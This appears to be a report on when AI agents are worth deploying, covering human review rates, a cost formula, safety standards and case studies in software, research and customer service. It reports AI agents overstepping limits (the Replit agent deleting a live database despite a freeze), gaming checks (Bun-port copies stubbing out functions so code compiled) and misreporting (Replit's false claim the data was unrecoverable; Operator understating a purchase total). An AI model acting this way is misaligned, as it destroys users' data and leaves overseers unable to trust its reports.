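The volume of code may affect how often people review it more than whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap. Developers who run many agents at once get far less review. Colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. Among repositories active throughout the period, the rate fell only to about 40%.

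### Stepping in only when needed

Supporters of agents reply that a good manager doesn't check everything, but lets people work and steps in when something looks wrong. Anthropic sees the same pattern in its study of agent autonomy, where experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions than new users but interrupted more often. The company concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it warns against rules that require approval of every action.

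At least some of these interruptions are real supervision. In a sample of 500,000, about a third supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. Others had little to do with catching mistakes. For example, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The study counts only the times people stepped in, so it doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed.

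Human supervision also seems to be less common on harder tasks. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

Skilled users still intervene often on long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines tasks its research staff gave to agents, including those that would take a person four to eight hours. Among the successful tasks of that length over the previous six months, an AI classifier found at least one human intervention in more than half. People who know the work well can therefore help an agent succeed, though some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway. The figure also excludes tasks that failed because nobody intervened.

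By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, someone who did nothing but supervise agents could spend only about 19 minutes on each hour of an agent's work.

An agent that asks for help when it is unsure needs less watching. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11% were to get approval. These questions can prevent misunderstandings, but an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are not noticeably better at spotting their own failures on open-ended tasks.

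A reviewer can catch more mistakes in the same time if the agent recognises which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose the billing agent handles 100 claims, gets ten wrong, and asks the clerk to check 20. If it recognises its mistakes well, those 20 might include eight of the ten wrong claims. If it chooses at random, they will include two on average, and checking them will take her just as long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

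Stepping in only when needed also suits software better than most work, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that people may be slower to adopt this kind of supervision in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Billing is somewhere in between, because a clerk can compare an amount with a record in seconds but may lack the medical knowledge to judge whether the doctor's note supports a diagnosis.

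The hospital can measure what share of mistakes its clerk catches by adding a few claims with known mistakes, some obvious and some plausible, to the ones she reviews each week. It would remove any she misses before they go out. If she catches only three in ten of the plausible mistakes, the hospital should plan for about seven in ten of the agent's own plausible mistakes to reach insurers and patients.

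## How to tell whether a use tolerates a given failure rate

No single success rate separates sound uses of agents from unsound ones. An agent that fails three times in a hundred can lose money if its mistakes are hard to catch, while one that fails three times in ten can be well worth having if they are easy to catch. If the hospital's clerk misses seven in ten of the billing agent's plausible-looking mistakes, the hospital needs to know how much the missed ones cost.

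### The value of one attempt

A firm can estimate the average value of one attempt by an agent as:

pB − (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L] − V

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, and B is the benefit if it does. If it fails, d is the chance that someone or something catches the error in time, R is the cost of redoing the work, and L is the loss from an uncaught error. V is the cost of verification, which the firm pays on every attempt. The part in square brackets is the average cost of a failure. If the model's fees are large enough to matter, the firm can add them to V.

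Suppose the hospital is considering one agent that fixes bugs in its internal software and another that decides whether patients get refunds. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Code fix | Refund decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 70% | 97% |
| Benefit (B) | $100 | $5 |
| Chance of catching an error (d) | 95% | 30% |
| Cost of redoing (R) | $10 | $5 |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | $500 | $300 |
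| Verification cost (V) | $15 | $0.50 |
| Average value of one attempt | about $45 | about −$2 |

The coding agent's successes bring in an average of $70 per attempt. Automated tests and a reviewer catch 19 of every 20 bad fixes, so the average failure costs only $34.50. The agent fails 30% of the time, so failures cost $10.35 per attempt. After $15 for checking, the hospital gains about $45 per attempt.

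The refund agent's successes bring in $4.85 per attempt. A failure costs $211.50 on average, because the clerk misses most wrong refunds, so a 3% failure rate costs about $6.35 per attempt. Checking costs another 50 cents, so the hospital loses about $2 per attempt.

The less accurate agent is therefore the better choice. The coding agent would break even at a 37% success rate, while the refund agent needs about 98%. But the coding agent's advantage depends on the checks. Without tests or review, the hospital would save the $15 but lose about $80 per fix. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten could still help someone who checks its work, but they wouldn't accept it running unattended.

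The hospital could also make the refund agent worthwhile without a better model. If it spent $2 on checking each decision and caught 90% of the errors, it would gain about $1.80 per decision. If it kept the cheap check but capped the loss at $100, it would gain about $2.20.

The formula doesn't count tasks that a person redoes correctly after catching an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar model that does. Counting those tasks would add at most $28.50 to the value of a code fix and less than five cents to that of a refund decision, so it wouldn't change which agent is better.

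A positive result isn't enough to justify using an agent, because an alternative may do better. If a clerk working alone produced an average gain of $1 per refund decision, the agent would need a success rate of about 98.4% to match her. The hospital should make the same calculation for a clerk, for a fixed program, and for dropping the task.

### Where the numbers come from

The loss from an uncaught error is often the hardest number to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call this loss the price of error and define it as the most an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake. They suggest perhaps $1 for a shop's search engine and more than $100 for medical notes.

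One paper estimates the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. It assumes an average payout of $500,000, one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses, and one wrong diagnosis in 100. About two thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error. About one wrong diagnosis in 1,500 would therefore lead to a lawsuit, for an average cost of about $333 per wrong diagnosis, although the paper also gives a rounder figure of $1,000. Both figures leave out the harm to patients who never sue, so they are closer to the doctor's loss than to the total loss.

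A firm may not need a precise figure for the cost of an uncaught error. If the other numbers stay the same, the refund agent breaks even when that cost is about $205, so the hospital only needs to know whether its real loss per error is above or below that.

Checking a model's work can take longer than people expect. *GDPval* (2025) compares AI models' work with that of human experts on tasks from real jobs. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an expert takes 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and about 109 minutes to review a draft. Even if the drafts were instant, an expert who reviewed every one could work at most 3.7 times as fast. Graders rated GPT-5's drafts better than the expert's own work 39% of the time. An expert who reviewed every draft and redid the rest would be 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Better models reduce the redoing, but the speedup can't exceed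 3.7 times until reviewing gets faster.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose each code fix also had a one in 100,000 chance of destroying the hospital's records, at a cost of $2 million. That risk costs an average of $20 per fix, so the agent would still seem to be worth about $25 per fix. But over 10,000 fixes, the hospital would have about a 10% chance of losing its records. If it couldn't survive that loss, the average gain wouldn't make up for it. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety violations as hard constraints for this reason. The hospital should make it impossible for the agent to delete records, rather than just count the risk as a $20 cost per fix.

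Attackers make averages misleading too, because they aim for the costliest errors. If an ordinary wrong refund costs $300 but the agent can pay out $2,000, the hospital should estimate fraud losses at $2,000 per refund. It should also assume that a fraudster who finds a working trick will repeat it until the agent reaches its daily limit. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks, so their measurements don't cover this risk.

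Copies of one model can also fail together. If the refund agent makes 1,000 decisions a month, about 21 errors go uncaught and cost $6,300. If the errors are independent, the number will rarely exceed 35. If the agent is instead perfect in 97% of months and a faulty update makes every decision wrong in the other 3%, the average loss is the same, but a bad month costs $210,000 unless somebody stops the agent.

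Different companies' models may share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors (1 would be a perfect match). These figures probably overstate the effect of the models' shared training, because a surprising event makes any forecaster, human or AI, wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that such findings depend on what researchers expect from independent models and on which models and questions they choose.

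The people who choose to use an agent often don't bear the losses it causes. Huang and colleagues show that delegating a task to AI can benefit a worker and harm her employer. In their default example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the worker is of middling speed and can't spot the AI's errors, delegating raises her payoff from 2.0 to 3.1, in abstract units, because it saves her effort, but it lowers her employer's from 6.75 to 4.9. A clerk who approves refunds unread to finish early also benefits at her employer's expense.

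Patients have even less say. If the hospital counts a leaked diagnosis only as the fine it expects to pay, the agent will look better than it is. Even if the hospital counts the full harm, its savings don't compensate the patient unless it pays her. Shared models can also concentrate the harm on a few people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues on how systems built from the same components can repeatedly exclude the same individuals. If one insurer's agent misreads a patient's unusual records, every other insurer's agent built on the same model might misread them too.

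### What aviation and industry allow

Engineers in safety-critical fields set a separate limit for each level of harm. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives these limits for failures in large aircraft:

| Worst effect of the failure | Most it may happen, per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Physical discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
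| Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths | about 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the last limit comes from a goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures on an aircraft could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen at most once in a billion hours.

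Industrial safety uses four "safety integrity levels". According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, the lowest allows between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours. The highest allows between one per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. Engineers choose a level based on how much they need to reduce a risk. In an example from the IEC (2022), which publishes the underlying standard, a hazard would kill one person about every ten years. A safety system that reduces the risk 80-fold lowers that to one death about every 800 years.

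*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, which falls short of these safety levels for railways. The comparison is rough because accuracy reflects every error per task, while the safety levels limit only dangerous failures per hour. Suppose an agent does ten tasks an hour, gets 1% wrong, and 1% of those errors are dangerous. It would fail dangerously about once every 1,000 hours, still 100 times as often as the lowest level allows.

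A firm would also struggle to show by testing that an agent met such a limit. To be 95% confident that dangerous failures happen less than once in 100,000 hours, it would need about 300,000 hours of realistic testing without one. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, it would need three billion. Aviation doesn't rely on testing alone for complex systems. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that software developers normally meet safety levels by building the software with increasingly rigorous methods. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports no commercial aircraft crash attributed to a failure in software certified under aviation's main software standard. These development methods are hard to apply to a language model because its developers train its behaviour rather than write it line by line.

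Most office work doesn't need limits like these, since a wrong invoice rarely injures anyone. But the hospital could borrow the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. One bad decision by the model should never be enough to release every patient's records; a second safeguard should also have to fail. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends using different technologies for the two safeguards so that one cause doesn't disable both. A limit in ordinary code is therefore a better backup than a second copy of the same model.

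### Comparing agents with people

An agent that sometimes fails can still be more reliable than a person. When HSE assesses industrial control systems, it typically assumes that if a safety system depends on a human operator, the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in 100 at best. Those figures are planning assumptions. For a measured example, Zellinger and Thomson cite a 2014 study by Singh and colleagues, which estimated that one in 20 adults experiences a diagnostic error each year. That rate can't be compared directly with an AI's error rate per diagnosis, because one adult may receive several diagnoses in a year.

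*GDPval* comes closer to a fair comparison because the model and the experts did the same tasks. Other experts examined a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human, and most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The "catastrophic" ratings, about 3% of the total, cover mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, catastrophic work would make up at most about 2% of all its drafts.

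That rate is worrying for unattended use, although GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and newer models probably do better. The exercise rated only the model's losing work, so it doesn't show that the model was more dangerous than the experts, who may have made catastrophic mistakes too.

To compare its agent with a clerk, the hospital should give both the same claims, with the same chance of someone catching their errors, and record what each error costs. A clerk who gets 2% of claims wrong, at $50 per error, loses $1 per claim on average, while an agent that gets 1% wrong, at $300 per error, loses $3.

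### Five questions to ask first

A firm can rule out many bad uses before it has good numbers by asking:

- Will someone or something catch a mistake before it does harm?
- Can the firm fully undo a mistake that gets through?
- Is everything the agent reads free of text from people who might want to mislead it?
- Does something other than the model limit the total loss?
- Is the agent better than a person, a fixed program, or not doing the task?

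Answering no to one of the first four questions doesn't always rule out an agent. The hospital can let an agent read strangers' emails if the agent can only sort them into folders, because the possible loss is small and staff can move the emails back. But if the answer to the last question is no, the hospital has no reason to use the agent, however safe it is.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology regulator, lists similar factors: how much error a task can tolerate, whether the agent's actions are reversible, what outside systems it can reach, and how much it can change. It also says that fixed workflows may suit some tasks better.

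The guide describes how Dayos, a software company, applied such questions to its own IT support. Dayos scored each kind of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. An agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

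The approach is sensible, but a firm also needs to consider hostile text. For example, staff can reverse a password reset in seconds, but if a thief requested it, he may keep what he learned from the emails he read. Such requests are low-risk only if ordinary software first verifies who is asking.

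## Uses where mistakes are cheap to find and undo

In the hospital's calculation, a coding agent that failed three times in ten was still worth about $45 per fix, because tests and a reviewer caught 95% of its bad fixes. Software is the largest current use of agents, so it matters whether real checks catch as many. In research, data analysis and drafting, a person can also see the agent's work before it affects anyone, but the effort needed to check it varies much more.

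### Software: most mistakes show up quickly

Programmers have spent decades building tools to catch and undo one another's mistakes. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Automated tests run the program and check whether it does what the developers expect. A colleague then reads the change. Version control, which records every change, lets the team return to an earlier version within minutes.

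These tools catch many of the mistakes agents make. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build the same application 90 times from one detailed specification. The most common defect was in packaging the program to run on other machines, which failed at the first attempt in 44% of runs. A developer will usually notice that at once. Giving agents a browser tool to test their own work raised costs by 42% to 68% without improving the results, so extra self-checking isn't always worth the money.

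### The Bun port

The most impressive example so far is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days, and the model fees came to about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He would never have spent that much engineering time on it, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time.

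Bun was unusually easy to check. Its developers had written the tests in a different language from either version, so both versions could be run against the same tests, which made more than a million separate checks. At least two other copies of Claude also looked for bugs in each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

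Sumner also had to watch the process closely. Early on, the copies interfered with one another's unfinished work. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some broken functions with placeholders. He changed their instructions, and these problems stopped.

The new version passed every test before Sumner merged it, yet it introduced 19 known regressions, or faults in things that used to work. In one case, Rust removed a check from the release build, and with it a step that the program needed. The debug build still worked, which made the fault easy to miss. The team has fixed all 19 regressions, which amount to about one per 28,000 lines of the original code. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

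Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so outside confirmation is useful. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which suggests that Anthropic ships the new version to its users. But few firms have a million checks, a working program to compare with, and the program's original author supervising the work. A hospital's billing software probably has far fewer tests, so an agent working on it would need smaller tasks and more human review.

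### More code, but not much more software

Agents increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone raised the number of commits, or recorded changes, by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%.

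The researchers attribute the gap to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-assisted output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight at some stage, output is (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3), where c is the code arriving and h is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code would then raise output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

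Demirer and his co-authors also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The study isn't a randomised trial and measures quality only indirectly. It also leaves out most software that firms build for their own use, so the hospital's gain could be quite different.

Randomised trials are better evidence about speed, but the latest one is inconclusive. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI could have slowed developers down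 by 9%.

METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger.

Developers' own estimates are much higher, but they are also doubtful. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew that people in earlier research had overestimated their gains. According to the review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), researchers measure productivity so differently in such studies that they can usually compare only the direction of their results.

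Checking takes up some of the time that agents save. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked users of coding agents how they had lost time. Of 67 substantive answers, 49% mentioned wrong or low-quality output and 18% mentioned having to verify it. The savings these users reported also leave out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. That time can be considerable, since each reviewer at the company He and colleagues studied had about twice as many changes to review.

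Checking may also get harder as people write less code themselves. In a user study, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents helped people complete an initial task more accurately but reduced their understanding of the code. The agents didn't help them extend the code accurately afterwards. That hardly matters for a throwaway prototype, but the hospital may have to maintain its billing software for ten years.

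### Security flaws that tests miss

Tests mostly check that a program does what it should, so they can miss a flaw that also lets it do something it shouldn't. Suppose an agent builds a web page where patients look up their bills. The page shows each patient the right bill and passes every test, but anyone who changes a number in the web address can read someone else's bill.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests whether coding agents write secure code when their instructions never mention security. It has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, and hidden tests check both whether the code works and whether it is secure. Six leading agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent at producing code that was both working and secure, Claude Fable 5, did so on 25.1%.

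The tasks come from places where real software had a serious flaw, so ordinary code should be safer. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI, which found at least one weakness in 12.1% of them. That figure excludes weaknesses the analysis couldn't detect.

People write insecure code too, so these rates alone don't show that agents are worse. But AI can make people overconfident. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a user study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote clearly less secure code than people without one, yet tended to trust it more. The assistant was an early one, but people who review code from today's agents could also trust it too much.

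Asking an agent to repair the flaws doesn't always work either. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 cases in which an agent's code passed its checks but didn't achieve the security goal. In 52 of them, the repair introduced a vulnerability, and in ten of those the agent wrote a password or other secret directly into the code. All 170 cases were known failures, so these counts don't show how often repairs fail. But they are a good reason to have a person with security training review any code that handles logins, payments or patients' records, because replacing the hospital's faulty bill page, even within minutes, wouldn't undo the disclosure of bills that strangers had already read.

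### When the agent can reach live data

Version control protects code, but it doesn't normally protect the data that a running program uses. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had a freeze in place to prevent any changes, but the agent deleted the database anyway. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, which he recovered himself.

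The freeze evidently didn't limit what the agent could do. Afterwards, Replit automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools, and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. If the databases had been separate from the start, the agent could have destroyed only test data. The case also shows why a firm should test its backups itself instead of asking the agent whether it can undo a mistake.

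Software development passes the five questions if the agent works on a copy of the code, has no access to live data or passwords, and can't release anything until it passes tests and a person approves it. If the agent reads bug reports from the public, it should also have no way to send data out. An agent is much harder to justify when someone who can't read code uses it to build a public website that stores private data, because that person has no good way to notice a security flaw.

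### Research: good engineering, poor judgement

Most research questions have no equivalent of a test suite. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, and researchers who had written those papers graded the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model that analyses tables has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and further funds for computing.

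The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing servers and wrote complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

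Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude. Newer models may do better.

The study also shows how hard such work is to check automatically. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the reviews mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers deserved rejection. Unlike most people who ask an agent a question, the human graders had worked on the same questions for months.

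Even expert review is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues note that when two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. So a firm that pays an expert to check an agent's research may still get the wrong verdict.

### Proofs and literature reviews

Some research is easy to check. A mathematician can ask an agent to write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. It rejects the proof if any step doesn't, however convincing the agent's explanation sounds. An agent that failed 99 times in 100 could still be useful here, because the mathematician can discard a failed attempt and lose little more than the fee for producing it. She only has to make sure that the formal statement means what she intended and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions.

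Literature reviews take much more work to check. Software can confirm that a cited paper exists, but someone has to read it to see whether it supports the claim. At eight minutes each, checking 60 citations would take eight hours, which could be as long as writing the review. Checking a sample is quicker but can easily miss errors. If three of the 60 citations don't support their claims and the reader checks 12 at random, she has about an even chance of missing all three.

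Missing sources are harder to find, because nothing in the review points to them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the original papers cited 69 and 52 works, while the agents cited 36 and 16. Shorter lists aren't necessarily worse, but the graders also complained that the agents hadn't justified their work well against earlier research. Both graders were impressed by the agents' literature searches, though, so agents may be better at finding sources than at using them.

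A firm can make citations faster to check by requiring the agent to quote the passage that supports each claim. Software can then confirm that the passage appears in the source, and a person can often judge in a minute whether it supports the claim. That would cut the checking time from eight hours to about one, though a passage quoted out of context can still mislead.

Research is a sound use for an agent when a person uses it to find sources and ideas that she then reads and judges, or when the answer is easy to verify. It isn't a sound use when someone will act on a finished report without checking the claims that matter to the decision. An agent that searches the web also reads text written by strangers, so it shouldn't have access to private files while searching.

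### Data analysis

An agent that analyses data usually writes code, which someone else can rerun to check the arithmetic. The choices behind the calculations are harder to check. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents provided code to reproduce their results, but the graders thought the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

Suppose the hospital asks an agent why insurers rejected more claims this year. The agent discards 400 claims that lack the insurer's name, and wrongly concludes that one clinic is responsible. Running the code again would give the same wrong answer. An analyst could find the mistake in minutes by comparing the number of claims in the analysis with the number in the accounts. She could also have the agent analyse an earlier year for which she knows the answer.

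Agents sometimes catch such errors themselves, but the hospital shouldn't rely on this. In one of the research projects, a new experiment seemed to reverse the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

If an agent has a read-only copy of the data and no way to send it elsewhere, a wrong analysis does no harm until someone acts on it. Under those conditions, agents are suitable for exploring data for ideas and for routine reports with totals that staff can check against the accounts. But if a hospital might close a clinic because of the result, a second analyst should first repeat the important parts without seeing the agent's work.

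### Drafting

Drafting is usually safe because nothing happens until a person sends the text, and that person often already knows the facts. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to write a letter contesting a rejected claim but only five to check a draft, a good draft saves her 15 minutes. If she has to reopen the patient's file to confirm every date, she may save only five. A bad draft can also waste its readers' time. Both of the agents' research papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one grader called the writing "dense and heavily hedged".

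The fifth question, whether an alternative would do better, rules out more drafting agents than the safety questions do. If the clerk already has the facts, a single call to a language model can write the letter, and a template may be enough for common cases. An agent is worth considering when it also has to gather the facts from several files. The agent should be able to save the letter as a draft but not send it.

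## Uses where mistakes reach other people or cannot be undone

If the hospital's drafting agent could also send its letters, a wrong date would reach the insurer before the clerk saw it. Many firms want agents for work like this, such as answering customers, spending money or changing systems that other people rely on. Whether such a use passes the five questions depends mostly on which actions the agent can take alone.

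The table gives the usual risks in six fields. These are judgements about typical cases, and a particular firm's risks may differ.

| Field | Typical error | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? | Hostile text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Wrong answer or refund | Customer, then the firm | Usually, if somebody notices | Some, since any customer can write to it |
| Web browsing and purchases | Unwanted order or booking | User, sometimes strangers | Sometimes | A lot, since anyone can publish a web page |
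| Computer operations | Deleted data or a stopped service | The firm and its customers | Only with separate backups | Little, unless it reads reports from the public |
| Payments and finance | Money sent to the wrong account | Payer or bank | Often not | A lot, since fraudsters want the money |
| Health care | Wrong dose or delayed treatment | Patient | Often not | Little in records, more in messages |
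| Law | Missed deadline or leaked document | Client | Often not | A lot in disputes, since opponents write much of it |

### Customer service

Several firms let AI answer customers without a person checking each reply, and some report good results. In Realtid's *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*, the technology chief of the digital bank Lunar says 80% of customer sessions end without a person taking over. In the bank's own ratings, 70% of those sessions get the top score, which he says is higher than when people answered everything. The comparison favours the AI because staff handled the hard sessions as well as the easy ones, while the AI's ratings leave out the sessions it passed to a person.

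Gradient Labs' *The Largest-Known AI Agent Deployment In Banking* (2026) describes an agent at an unnamed European bank with about 10 million users. The agent has 84% customer satisfaction and scores 98% on quality checks, better than the bank's human staff. It draws on more than 1,200 help articles and about 700 pieces of guidance extracted from past conversations, and separate checks screen every reply before it goes out. Gradient Labs sells the agent, so these figures need outside confirmation. Even if the quality score meant that the agent handled 98% of conversations correctly, it would still get 200 wrong in every 10,000.

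Satisfied customers may also have received wrong answers. Jake Moffatt, whose case the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, but the airline refused claims made after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and learned of the mistake only later. A firm that measured satisfaction and closed sessions would probably have counted the chat as a success that day.

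Fifteen months later, the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the case doesn't show how often LLM agents make such mistakes. A small-claims decision from British Columbia also doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a firm would be unwise to assume that a link to the right policy protects it when its agent promises something different.

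Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, shows both what customer-service AI can do and where it falls short. According to TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment*, Klarna's assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, resolved requests in under two minutes instead of 11, and cut repeat enquiries by 25%. The article suggests that some of the drop in repeat enquiries might come from people who didn't want to deal with a chatbot again.

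In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring freelance customer service staff, and Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to speak to a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained about generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions.

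Many headlines called this a reversal. Siemiatkowski replied that the company was giving AI more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

If Klarna's figures are right, the savings are real but modest for a company of its size. In its filing for a stock market listing, Klarna put the assistant's 2024 savings at $39 million, and The Information said the AI savings in the filing looked "pitifully small". Customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. But Klarna's active users grew 32% over the same period, so cost per user fell about 10%.

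Klarna's experience therefore supports using AI for routine questions, with enough experienced staff to answer the rest. Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, kept its staff from the start. Its chatbot can handle about 47% of enquiries, and the company retrained many employees as interior design advisers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*.

An agent is a sound choice for answering common questions from approved articles, checking order status, and drafting replies to complaints. It can also issue small refunds if ordinary code checks the order, sets the amount, and returns the money to the original card. Code should handle these steps because charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation in the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues. An agent should need a person's approval to promise exceptions to a policy, close accounts, or change the address or bank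 details on file.

The hospital's agent could tell patients how to get a copy of a bill. It shouldn't tell them on its own whether their insurance covers an operation, because a patient might have the operation and discover the mistake only when the bill arrives.

### Web browsing and purchases

In February 2025, a Washington Post journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. According to the article, reprinted in the NZ Herald, Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It switched to Instacart, where the journalist had a saved credit card, and bought a dozen for $13.19. The order came to $31.43 with a tip and fees, but Operator reported the total as $19.68.

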